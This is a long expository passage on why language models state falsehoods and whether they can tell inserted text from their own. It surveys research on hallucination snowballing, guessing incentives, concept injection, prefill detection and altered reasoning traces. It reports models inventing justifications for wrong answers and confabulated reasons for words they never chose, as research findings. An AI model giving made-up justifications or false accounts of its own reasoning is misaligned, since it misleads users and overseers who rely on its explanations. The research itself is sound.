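- Given a list of 12 one-way flights, can a traveller get from one city to another? The answer was always no.

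A wrong answer to any of these questions needs a specific false claim to support it, such as a factorisation, a senator's name or a flight that isn't on the list. The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.67 per cent of GPT-4's replies and 98.40 per cent of ChatGPT's. Every wrong answer came with a justification, and the researchers extracted the false claim from it and asked the same model about that claim in a new conversation.

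| Model and questions | Wrong answers | False claims the model rejected separately | Wrong answers when reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, primes | 74.8% | 92.5% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4, senators | 87.0% | 74.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4, flights | 88.4% | 94.3% | 4.2% |
| ChatGPT, primes | 67.8% | 36.9% | 0.4% |
| ChatGPT, senators | 30.6% | about two-thirds | 0% |
| ChatGPT, flights | 82.0% | 96.6% | 27.8% |

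On average, GPT-4 rejected 87 per cent of its false claims and ChatGPT 67 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to questions that invite the model to answer before explaining and that take more sequential steps than the network can compute in one forward pass. The first token is therefore partly a guess. Only about 11 per cent of the whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime, so "No" is a reasonable guess for a network that can't finish the test. That guess was always wrong because every number in the set was prime, and the error rates would probably be lower on a mixed set.

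After "No, it can be factored into", no pair of numbers makes the sentence true. The false factorisation therefore doesn't show that the model is bad at division. To continue truthfully, the model would have to take back the "No", which Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 do in only a few cases.

The rejection rates may overstate what the models knew. The researchers report checks only on false claims, so a model inclined to answer "no" to any question about divisibility would also score well. Rejecting a factorisation is easier than producing a correct answer, just as recognition is easier than recall, as described in the previous section.

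When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the question, GPT-4's average error rate fell from 83.4 to 3.9 per cent and ChatGPT's from 60.1 to 9.4 per cent (last column of the table). Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 instead made little difference. The added prompt delays the answer but also gives the model more computation, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the first word. Replacing "No" with "Yes" in the same reply would isolate it. Bigelow and colleagues made a similar substitution when they replaced "Mia" with "Robin" at a forking token.

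When a model reasons before answering, the early error can also occur in the reasoning. In one flight question, ChatGPT wrote that there were three flights from city E when there were only two, then listed a third that didn't exist. When asked separately about the 58 false claims behind its remaining errors, GPT-4 rejected 55. Both models are old, and current models with a reasoning trace can do the calculation before the visible reply starts. But asking for a verdict before the reasons, with the trace switched off, recreates the conditions of the experiment.

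### Errors that make later errors more likely

An earlier mistake can also harm later answers that aren't meant to justify it. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. In every turn the user named a word, and the model added its number to a running total. Most models were almost always right on the first turn, but even Qwen3 32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs.

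The researchers then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model correctly added the next word's value to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the previous total was 40 instead of 35 and the next word was worth 5, then 45 counted as correct. Accuracy still fell as the share of wrong totals rose, even though carried-over mistakes didn't lower the score by themselves.

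Larger models coped better with long conversations but not with errors in them. DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, with about a trillion, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier totals were right, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of learning from examples in the prompt, since a model's own wrong totals act as examples of how to do the task badly. LeCun's decay formula assumes a constant error rate, but here the rate rises with the mistakes already in the text.

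Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning traces did not mention those answers. Reinforcement learning may also have made them less likely to continue a pattern. For models without reasoning, deleting earlier turns helped, but prompting them to check their answers helped only partly. Adding up numbers is an artificial task, but the researchers also report the effect in tests where models act as agents, including in a simulated web shop.

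### When the right answer had some of the probability

A wrong answer to a factual question may begin at a token where the right answer was also fairly probable. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, measured how much probability the right answer had at the commitment step, the point where the answer itself begins. Several tokens can begin the same answer, so they added their probabilities:

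P(answer c) = Σ p(v | text so far), summed over every token v in S_c

S_c contains the first token of each accepted name and spelling of the right answer. In one case the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The network gave "Saint" a probability of 0.244, "C" 0.131 and "St" 0.115, about 0.5 in total. But "Mos", which begins "Moscow", had 0.312. Greedy decoding picks the most probable single token, so it picked "Mos".

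Yeom and colleagues asked each of nine post-trained Qwen and Llama models 3,000 questions. They call a wrong answer a commitment failure if the first tokens of the right answer had a combined probability of at least 0.2. The table covers six of the nine models.

| Model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | Wrong first token | Right first token, wrong continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 2,751 | 453 (16%) | 81 | 372 |
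| Qwen3.5 9B | 2,117 | 667 (32%) | 128 | 539 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1,908 | 777 (41%) | 114 | 663 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,559 | 401 (16%) | 84 | 317 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,018 | 657 (33%) | 178 | 479 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,659 | 780 (47%) | 170 | 610 |

The share of commitment failures rises with model size in both families, but the results don't establish the claim in the paper's subtitle that larger models "misfire despite knowing the answer". In about 80 per cent of the commitment failures, the model wrote a token that can begin the right answer and then continued wrongly. If the right answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine", the whole probability of "Adam" counts towards Adam Smith. If "Adam" has a probability of 0.9 and "Smith" has a probability of 0.01 after it, the probability of the full right answer is only 0.009.

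Many answers share a first token and nothing else. If one accepted name for a band starts with "The", answering with any other band whose name starts with "The" counts as partial knowledge. If the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, 1987 has the same first three tokens as 1984. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that a shared first token doesn't show whether the model believed the right answer or had committed to a different phrase. They found that in the two largest post-trained models, the second token also fitted an accepted name in 77 to 83 per cent of these cases, but a wrong answer can share its first two tokens with the right one, as 1987 does with 1984.

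The cases with a wrong first token are better evidence, because the probability on the right answer's tokens was separate from the token the model wrote. They make up only 3 to 10 per cent of all wrong answers, and most don't resemble the Saint Basil's example. In the typical case, the wrong token was 1.13 to 1.65 times as probable as all the spellings of the right answer combined, depending on the model. Combining the different spellings before choosing corrected only 2.4 per cent of these cases in Llama 3.1 70B, or about four of its 1,659 wrong answers.

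The rise with scale may therefore mean that larger models make more near misses. A model that correctly narrows a question down to two equally likely answers will be wrong half the time, and each of those errors counts as a commitment failure. The number of wrong answers where the right answer had a probability below 0.2 fell from 2,158 for the smallest Llama model to 879 for the largest.

Yeom and colleagues attribute the trend to post-training. When the first token was wrong, its average probability rose from 0.31 in the smallest post-trained Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, but was about 0.3 in the corresponding base models. But the rate of commitment failure also rose in Llama's base models, from 18 to 40 per cent, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen had nearly the same rate before and after post-training. Post-training seems to raise the probability of the wrong token, but does not seem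 necessary for the rise in such failures.

The evidence covers short answers. For full-sentence answers, the paper gives conflicting results. When the reply was wrong, the average probability on the right answer was given as 0.77 in one passage and almost zero in another.

### A divided distribution and a flat statement

Suppose a model gives 1931 a probability of 0.7 and 1932 a probability of 0.3 as the year a bridge opened. With greedy decoding, it always writes "The bridge opened in 1931." With sampling at temperature 1, it writes "The bridge opened in 1932" three times in ten.

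If the probabilities are well calibrated, greedy decoding gives the right year in 70 per cent of such cases, because it always picks the more probable year. Sampling is right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), because it sometimes picks the less probable one. With either method, "The bridge opened in 1931" looks the same whether the model gave that year a probability of 0.7 or 0.999. A user could estimate that probability by sampling many replies.

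To convey its uncertainty, the model has to write a different sentence, such as "It probably opened in 1931, but it may have been 1932." Predicting human text doesn't necessarily teach it this. If seven documents in ten give 1931 and three give 1932, each author may state the year without expressing doubt. A model that predicts these documents well learns to produce the two flat statements in the same proportions, but it doesn't learn from them when to write "probably".

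The first draw can also affect what follows. Once the model has written 1932, it may add, when asked for more detail, that bad weather delayed the opening by a year.

### Different ways to say something false

The statement that the bridge opened in 1932 could have several causes, which matter for judging a model's truthfulness.

When a model doesn't know a fact, the network has no information that favours the right answer, so no choice of sampling rule can fix the error. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

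Misselection happens when the network gives the right answer more probability than any other, but the software writes a different one. Sampling "1932" from the 70/30 distribution is misselection if the bridge opened in 1931. So is choosing "Mos" when the probability of Saint Basil's is split among several spellings. If the network had given 1932 the higher probability, the error would be a mistaken belief, however probable 1931 remained. Most of Yeom and colleagues' cases with a wrong first token are of this kind.

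When a model justifies an earlier false statement, it adds new false ones, as in the 13 × 745 example. The original error may come from missing knowledge, selecting the wrong token or too little computation. The justification can make the error more harmful, because a specific factorisation or a senator's name looks like evidence.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that snowballing is deception. A deceiver represents a statement as false and makes it in order to give someone a false belief. Snowballing can look like deception because the model rejects its own claim in another conversation, but that rejection came from a separate run on a different prompt. The researchers had no access to the network's hidden states, and their experiment gives no evidence that the network represented the factorisation as false while writing it, or that the user's beliefs influenced what it wrote.

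To show deception, researchers would need evidence that the network represented the truth when it wrote the falsehood, and that the effect on the reader helped cause the falsehood. They might find, for example, that the model stops making the statement when it would no longer mislead anyone. Generating one token at a time doesn't rule out deception, since a model can prepare a false statement as well as a true one. But the same process also produces confident falsehoods without an aim to deceive.

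### Why training rewards guessing

A model that doesn't know an answer could write "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that both stages of training discourage this.

The first stage of training teaches the model to match the distribution of human text, including facts that follow no pattern. Someone's birthday, for example, can't be worked out from other birthdays. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated base model's error rate must be at least roughly the share that appear only once in its training data. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent wrong. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise wrote "I don't know" would avoid such errors, but it would be a poor model of human text.

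Kalai and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on the model writing one token at a time. Leaving computation aside, they argue, this matters no more than the fact that people speak one word at a time. Their argument covers cases where the model lacks knowledge, such as someone's birthday. Zhang and colleagues' prime number questions are different, because the model hasn't done the computation it needs when it writes its first word.

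Post-training could teach the model to abstain, but most tests reward guessing. They usually give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If an answer has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when it is uncertain. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

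They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

The average score for answering is positive only when p is greater than t. In the bridge example, a threshold of 0.5 makes the penalty 1, so answering "1931" earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. A threshold of 0.75 raises the penalty to 3, and the same answer loses 0.2 points on average, so the model should write "I don't know" instead.

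According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate replies often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. So post-training on their ratings can also reward a plausible invented answer more than "I don't know."

The incentive to guess is clear, but Kalai and colleagues don't measure how much of current models' guessing it causes. If guessing depends partly on what developers reward, models with similar knowledge should differ in how often they decline to answer.

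### Tests that give credit for not answering

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, introduced AA-Omniscience, a test that allows such a comparison. It contains 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, and models can't use web search. Right answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it, and abstaining has no effect, on a scale from −100 to 100.

The test also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those where it abstained. bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language news report, gives a rate of 86 per cent for GPT-5.5, 50 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 was right on 57 per cent of all questions, so it was wrong on 86 per cent of the remaining 43 per cent, or 37 per cent of the total.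 Its score of 20 is 57 minus 37.

The same arithmetic gives approximate results for the other two models, using the scores that Artificial Analysis published in April 2026.

| Model | Score | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 33 | 55% | 22% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 46% | 20% | 35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 57% | 37% | 6% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini had nearly the same number of right answers, but GPT-5.5 gave many more wrong ones because it rarely abstained. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reports that xAI's Grok 4.20 set a record low hallucination rate of 22 per cent, despite scoring well below the leading models on general ability. Both comparisons support the view that how often a model guesses is partly separate from how much it knows, but they don't show whether the difference comes from training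 rewards, instructions to the model or something else.

A model can have a low hallucination rate without being useful, because it can decline nearly every question it would get wrong, however few it gets right. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1 per cent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model.

Scores rose considerably during 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on a new version of the test. Artificial Analysis lists Claude Opus 5.5 next with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the most right answers, 68 per cent. If the new version calculates the score in the same way, Fable 5.1 was wrong on about 22 per cent of the questions and abstained or was partly right on only 10 per cent. On the same assumption, Gemini 4 Carbon took first place by making fewer wrong guesses. It was not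 among the three most accurate entries, the lowest of which got 66 per cent right, so it was wrong on at most about 12 per cent.

Abstaining is harder in long replies, which may contain dozens of claims that each call for a different degree of confidence. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test of three-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. The best system tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated in about 30 per cent of cases, and in about 60 per cent without it. Models that reasoned more also wrote longer answers, with more claims that could be wrong.

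On research questions, web search reduced Claude Opus 4.5's rate of citing nonexistent sources from 38.6 to 7 per cent, and its rate of making claims that the cited source didn't support from 83.9 to 29.5 per cent. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.5, but the remaining errors show that a model can start with a real reference and still invent its contents.

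## Whether a model can tell its own words from inserted ones

When GPT-4 defended its wrong "No" about 9677, it had generated that word itself. A researcher could instead have typed "No" into the reply and let the model continue. Text inserted this way is called a prefill. The network's input doesn't mark whether a token was generated or inserted, so a model can tell the difference only by comparing the token with what it had predicted for that position.

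The comparison is possible because the pass before each word leaves results in the key-value cache. Suppose researchers insert a word into half of all replies, choosing evenly from a list of 50. If p is the probability the model gave a word and r is the chance that the researchers would pick it, then

P(inserted | word) = r / (r + p)

For an out-of-place "bread", r is 0.02 and p might be 0.0001, so the word is almost certainly an insertion (0.995). But if the researchers draw the inserted word from the model's own next-token distribution, r equals p for every word, so the result is always 0.5 and no model can do better than chance. A model can recognize an insertion only when it differs from what the model would have written.

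The network could correctly identify "bread" as inserted from the conversation text alone, because the word doesn't fit, without using its earlier states. To find out whether it uses those states, researchers have to change them while leaving the text the same.

### An out-of-place "bread"

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested this on nine Claude models. The user asked what word came to mind on reading a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall." Lindsey prefilled the reply with an unrelated word, in one case "bread", and the user then asked whether the model had meant to say that or it was an accident. Claude Opus 4.1 normally replied that it was an accident.

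In a second version the text stayed the same, but Lindsey added a vector for "bread" to the hidden states over the sentence before the prefilled word. The vector was the model's hidden states when a user asked about bread, minus their average for other words. Opus 4.1 now claimed it had meant to say "bread" and gave a reason why the word had come to mind, though in this example it then retreated from the claim.

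Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words, using a vector for some other word as a control. Adding the matching vector made Opus 4.1 call the prefilled word an accident significantly less often, and the effect was largest slightly past the middle layer. Adding the vector after that word, at the user's follow-up question, had no similar effect. The model's verdict therefore depended partly on hidden states from before the reply. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effects, and many of the older models showed smaller ones.

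This does not show that the network checks a stored plan. The vector changed the states at the sentence, so it may have made the sentence seem to be about bread. A model that worked out a fitting word afresh from those states would also accept "bread". Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, so the injection had not simply overwritten the text, but he acknowledges a range of possibilities between rereading the text and consulting a finished intention. The experiment used a single form of prompt and an intervention that does not occur in ordinary use, and the vectors may carry meanings beyond the intended word.

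### Questions that invite "yes"

Lindsey also told the models that researchers could inject a "thought" and asked them directly whether they detected one. At the best injection layer and strength, Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. When Lindsey asked the vaguer question of whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20 to 42 per cent of 50 trials, but only two of the replies suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

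A vector that pushes a model towards "yes" could produce the same result without detection. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found this in Llama 3.1 8B. When they injected a strong vector at the first layer, the model seemed to detect it with 97 per cent accuracy. They then injected the same vectors while asking questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The score for "yes" relative to "no" rose by 3.22 on these questions and by 3.19 on the question about injection. The two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 across all layers and strengths.

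Lindsey had run a similar control on Opus 4.1, with 20 unrelated questions, and found no increase in affirmative answers. The "bread" test is also partly protected against a bias towards "yes". Such a bias would make the model accept the prefilled word, but a vector for an unrelated word should cause the same bias, and Lindsey compared the effect with that control too.

Later results are mixed. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports little evidence of a general bias towards "yes", but at many layers its models answered "yes" as often to a third-person version of the question as to the one about themselves. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) finds that an injected concept activates features in layers soon after the injection, which suppress later features that otherwise promote "No". A general bias towards "yes" would not easily explain this mechanism.

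Questions without a yes/no answer avoid the problem. When Hahami and colleagues injected a vector at one of ten sentences and asked which one, Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly up to 88 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance. It also identified which of two sentences had the stronger injection with up to 83 per cent accuracy. Both abilities disappeared when they injected the vector in later layers.

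A model may detect that something is unusual without detecting that anyone intervened. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept and nobody altered its hidden states directly. Four open-weight models often classified these trials as injections, even when instructed to distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' reports reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual. For inserted words, this means a model may register that "bread" is odd without having any information about who wrote it.

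### Lower entropy on a model's own text

Researchers can look for a difference in the next-token distribution instead of asking the model whether it wrote the text. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five post-trained models answer the same 20 questions. They then ran each model over all the answers as if they were its own replies and measured the entropy of its predictions. Every model's predictions had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's.

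Qwen's predictions were most confident on Qwen's answers, which suggests that Llama's lower entropy on its own answers isn't just a result of Llama writing more predictable text. If it were, Qwen's predictions should also have been most confident on Llama's answers.

The gap was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 at about 70 billion, on a scale where an even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69. It also depended on post-training. Asvin G. and Lindsey found no gap when the base version of Llama 3.1 70B read the same answers, but this is weak evidence, since the post-trained version had written them. Their test of OLMo-3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, is better because each version read text that it had produced itself:

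- The base model showed essentially no gap.
- After training on example replies, a gap appeared, but only where the text stood in the assistant's turn.
- After training on pairs of better and worse replies, it also appeared in the user's turn and in plain text.
- Reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers widened it further.

The gap therefore appeared before the model was trained on its own replies. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that training on the assistant's turns makes the model more confident on those turns, and that this confidence then reinforces itself.

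Their explanation relies on surprisal, S = −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. Entropy H is the surprisal to expect on average. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, H is 0.33. The likely token has a surprisal of 0.11 and the unlikely one 2.30, about seven times the expected amount. The researchers appended tokens of different probabilities to fixed texts and measured how the entropy of the next prediction changed:

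ΔH / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

The sensitivity a was similar in chats and web text, and in the base and post-trained models. The constant β was close to zero except in the chat format, where it was strongly negative. Entropy in a chat therefore fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected, and rose again after an improbable one.

Steering showed that Llama uses its internal representation of surprisal. Pushing its hidden states in the direction that represents high surprisal raised the entropy of its predictions, and pushing them the other way lowered it. The hidden states also represent entropy itself, but steering along that representation changed the output by no more than 0.06. A long stretch of the model's own text contains few unexpectedly improbable tokens, which would keep entropy low, whereas inserted text can raise it.

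### Choosing a topic before the first token

An inserted opening can also conflict with a topic the model was about to choose. Asvin G. and Lindsey gave Llama 3.1 70B eight open-ended requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and sampled 50 replies to each at temperature 1. On all eight, the post-trained model concentrated on fewer topics than the base model and chose its most common one more often.

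Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret this as a commitment made before the first token. But like other resampling results, the counts can't show whether the network determined the topic only when it reached the noun or before then.

In a second, more direct test, the researchers took the start of a reply to a specific request, such as "Haggis is" in answer to "Describe haggis", and placed it after the open request for any food. In every domain, the text that followed had higher entropy after the open request than after the specific one. One sentence in the paper says the opposite, but the abstract and the figure both support this direction. The base model showed the reverse pattern, which suggests that the result isn't just due to the
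 extra uncertainty an open request might leave. The result therefore fits the view that the post-trained model had already leaned towards another food, and that "Haggis is" conflicted with it.

### Changing the stored request

Llama 3.1 70B could also report some prefills when asked. Researchers told the model there was a 50 per cent chance that they had written the beginning of its reply, and asked it to answer the question, examine its answer and end by saying whether the reply was prefilled. In five of the eight domains, it reliably reported a prefill when given openings of 4 to 15 tokens.

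To find what the verdict depends on, Asvin G. and Lindsey changed the key-value cache. They replaced the stored keys and values at the user's request with those from the paired request and left the text of the reply alone. This worked in two directions:

- The model had answered the open request freely, and the researchers swapped in the cache for "Describe haggis". In all eight domains, the model then wrongly reported a prefill for at least one timing of the swap. A swap at the first token was enough in five.
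- The model had continued a prefilled opening about haggis, and the researchers swapped in the same cache. The probability of the verdict "prefilled" had been between 0.56 and 0.99 in the five domains. It fell below 0.01 in four and to 0.16 in the fifth.

The reply was the same before and after a late swap, so its wording can't explain why the model's verdict changed. Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that the model compares the reply with an intention stored at the user's tokens.

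But those tokens also store the request. After the first kind of swap, later passes attend to "Describe haggis", so a reply about pizza no longer answers that request. A model that only checked whether the reply fitted the request would change its verdict in the same way. This explanation fits the unswapped prefills less well, because haggis is a good answer to a request for any food. In those cases, the model may have compared haggis with the food it would probably have chosen, or "Haggis is" may just have been an abrupt way to begin. An experiment that changed the planned food but not the request would separate these explanations.

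The swap also showed that the verdict doesn't come from the signal that raises entropy. The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the whole answer, just before the model began examining that answer. By then the network had already processed the surprising tokens, so it must have made the comparison while producing the verdict. The researchers then split the effect of the swap into a part along the directions that represent entropy and surprisal and a part containing everything else. The first part alone didn't change the verdict, and the second reproduced the full effect.

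A model can respond to an insertion in two separate ways. Its predictions become less certain as it continues, whether or not anyone asks about the insertion. If someone does ask, it can also make a comparison that uses other information. The first response can happen without the second, so an inserted word may have affected the model's predictions even if the model doesn't mention it.

### Replacing every "the"

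*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) measured both kinds of response without warning the models. Nineteen open models, with roughly 2 to 72 billion parameters, each answered 100 simple factual questions. Whenever a model produced the word "the", the software replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", before the next pass. Each question was run with 101 different replacements, for a total of 10,100 trials per model.

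Cetoli measured the average surprisal of the eight tokens after each replacement and compared it with that of the same model's undisturbed answer. Three of the 19 models also served as judges. They decided by majority vote whether each reply remarked on an odd word, gave the right answer, derailed into incoherence or fixation, or explicitly stated that one word had replaced another. A reply could fall into several categories. The table shows seven of the 19 models.

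| Model | Remarked on an odd word | Right answer | Derailed | Stated a replacement | Rise in surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 46% | 48% | 76% | 1.3% | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 42% | 31% | 84% | 0.0% | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14% | 32% | 82% | 0.0% | 0.38 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 13% | 12% | 97% | 0.0% | 0.54 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 3% | 28% | 82% | 0.0% | 0.40 |
| Phi-4 14B | 1% | 48% | 62% | 0.0% | 0.30 |
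| Gemma 4 26B | 1% | 36% | 79% | 0.0% | 0.06 |

Surprisal rose in all 19 models, by 0.06 to 0.54. A rise of 0.54 means the typical probability of the tokens the model wrote was 58 per cent of its normal value. Yet the models stated that a word had been replaced in fewer than 0.1 per cent of all replies, and most of those replies came from Qwen2.5 14B. The size of the rise did not predict how often a model commented on the odd word. The rise was largest in gpt-oss-20B, which commented much less often than Qwen2.5 14B.

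The rise in surprisal shows that the stray "scarf" disturbed the network's predictions, but not that the network distinguished it from a word of its own. A stray word makes any text harder to continue, whoever put it there. The rise was also measured against the average over the whole undisturbed answer, not against the same point in it.

When models did comment on an inserted word, they usually gave an ordinary explanation, such as a joke or a typing error. Gemma 3 27B said of the scarves in its answer, "I was trying to be playful". Qwen2.5 72B apologised for writing "Rowboat" and claimed that it had meant to write "That's all!" Qwen2.5 14B treated "doormat" as a typing error in the user's question, which contained no such word. Replies that described a replacement were rare, and in one of them Qwen2.5 14B placed it in the question instead of its own answer.

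These conditions made the right explanation hard to reach. Typing errors are common in the text models learn from, while software that swaps words during writing is not, so a typing error is the more reasonable explanation for a model that hasn't been warned. The software also kept replacing "the" while the model was commenting on the problem, which helped derail replies. Cetoli tested models small enough to run on one graphics card, several of them compressed, so the results may not hold for the strongest current systems.

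### Altered reasoning traces

Warning a model that its reasoning trace may have been altered helps it only a little in detecting the changes. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, altered half the traces of four large open models, told the models that this might have happened and asked them whether it had. Accuracy was usually only modestly above the 50 per cent expected by chance, often not significantly so, and it stayed at chance when the models were not warned.

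Even when the researchers deleted the second half of a trace, most results on two of the three sets of problems were not significantly better than chance. Results were similar when they replaced the entire trace with another model's trace for the same problem. The models did no better when they had to note a change while still reasoning than when they judged the finished trace.

Napa and colleagues then told the models what kind of change they had made and asked where it was. The models located where a step had been paraphrased or deleted only a few per cent of the time. Accuracy was higher for inserted steps unrelated to the problem, ranging from 42.5 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B to 89.5 per cent for Qwen3-235B. In a related yes/no test, accuracy fell well below chance when the inserted step was on topic but didn't follow from the rest.

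The models were also about equally good at spotting changes in their own traces and in other models' traces. If they had compared the text with what they had been about to write, they should have done better on their own. This suggests that they instead detected steps that would seem odd in anyone's reasoning. Even untampered traces are full of abrupt turns and repetitions, which may make subtle changes especially hard to find.

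### Familiar style or an earlier intention

The lower entropy on a model's own text could also come from style. Each post-trained model has its own habits of phrasing and structure, and a network trained to produce those habits will predict them better than another model's. It can do this without a record of what it intended or any information about who wrote the text. Asvin G. and Lindsey repeated their comparison with all five models instructed to write as pirates or as scientists, and each still had the lowest entropy on its own text. This rules out an explanation based only on the default assistant's style, but each model could still have its own style when writing as a pirate or a scientist.

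Lindsey cites conflicting research on whether models can pick out their own writing when asked. One group found some ability, while another found that models merely chose the answer they considered best. Napa and colleagues' results suggest that models don't reliably recognize their own style when judging whether reasoning is theirs, since the models they tested often failed to notice that a whole trace came from another model.

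Style can't explain the "bread" experiment, because the reply was the same single word each time and the model's verdict still changed. The cache swaps also changed the verdict on an identical reply. Both results require the network to use something from before the reply, but neither shows whether that was an intention or the meaning of the prompt. Asvin G. and Lindsey think models probably combine several methods, including recognising their style and comparing text with cached intentions.

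The two explanations predict different results for a disguised insertion. If a tamperer imitates the model's phrasing but changes the topic, a style check should miss the insertion, but a comparison with the model's earlier intention could catch it. If the tamperer keeps the intended topic but changes the style, the reverse should hold. No experiment described here varied style and topic independently.

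### Reasons given afterwards

In the "bread" experiment, Lindsey inserted the word, so its true origin is known. Opus 4.1's acceptance of the word after the injection depended on its hidden states, but its explanation of how the word had come to mind described a choice it never made. Lindsey warns that details in successful reports of injected thoughts, such as a claim that a concept felt unusually intense, may also be invented.

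Singh and colleagues point to research from the 1970s in which people also made up explanations of their own behaviour. A language model's explanation is more text, which the network generates from the conversation and its cached states. A plausible reason can be a probable continuation even if it played no part in producing the earlier words.

In one example from the prefill experiment with Llama, the model correctly decided that its description of a colour was prefilled, explaining that the first sentence was "a bit more poetic than my usual tone". The instructions had suggested checking for an unfamiliar voice. But cache swaps reversed such verdicts without changing a word of the reply, so style did not decide those verdicts. The model may therefore have been right about the colour description for a reason other than the one it gave.

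A model's statement that it didn't mean to write a word therefore deserves more weight than its explanation of why it wrote one, though even that statement is useful mainly when the word is plainly out of place. Users can test some explanations by removing the supposed cause. Suppose a model's explanation for answering "Sydney" is that the question mentioned the Opera House. Users can sample many answers with and without the mention, and if "Sydney" appears just as often without it, the mention did not make that answer more likely.

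## Systems that draft, revise or predict several tokens

An ordinary language model can't remove the word "bread" from its reply, even if it goes on to write that the word was unintended. Some systems avoid this problem by writing a draft before the reply or by changing words they have already written, and others learn to predict several tokens at once. Comparing these systems with ordinary models helps to separate the limits caused by writing one token at a time from those with other causes.

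### Answering with and without a draft

The most common draft is a reasoning trace, which the model can reread but not change. A model asked for the capital of Australia can write "Sydney" in its trace and still reply "Canberra".

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) measured what a trace adds by testing three models that can answer with or without one: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B. They asked 2,000 factual questions, most of which required a single fact and no calculation. For each question they sampled 100 answers in each mode and estimated how often at least one of k answers would be right. Traces raised this figure for every model, often by more as k grew. With a trace, the models could therefore reach some answers that they almost never gave without one.

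The gain is surprising because these questions require little reasoning. In one experiment, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's trace with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6 per cent with no trace to 26.2 per cent on one set of questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on the other. Real traces gave about 28 and 57 per cent. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the number of tokens mattered. On the first set, filler longer than about 2,000 tokens made the results worse.

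A real trace can give the network more positions at which to compute in parallel and also lengthen the chain of dependent steps. Filler only adds positions, because the words fed back are the same whatever the network computes. Gekhman and colleagues nevertheless describe the filler as a way past the limited depth of a forward pass.

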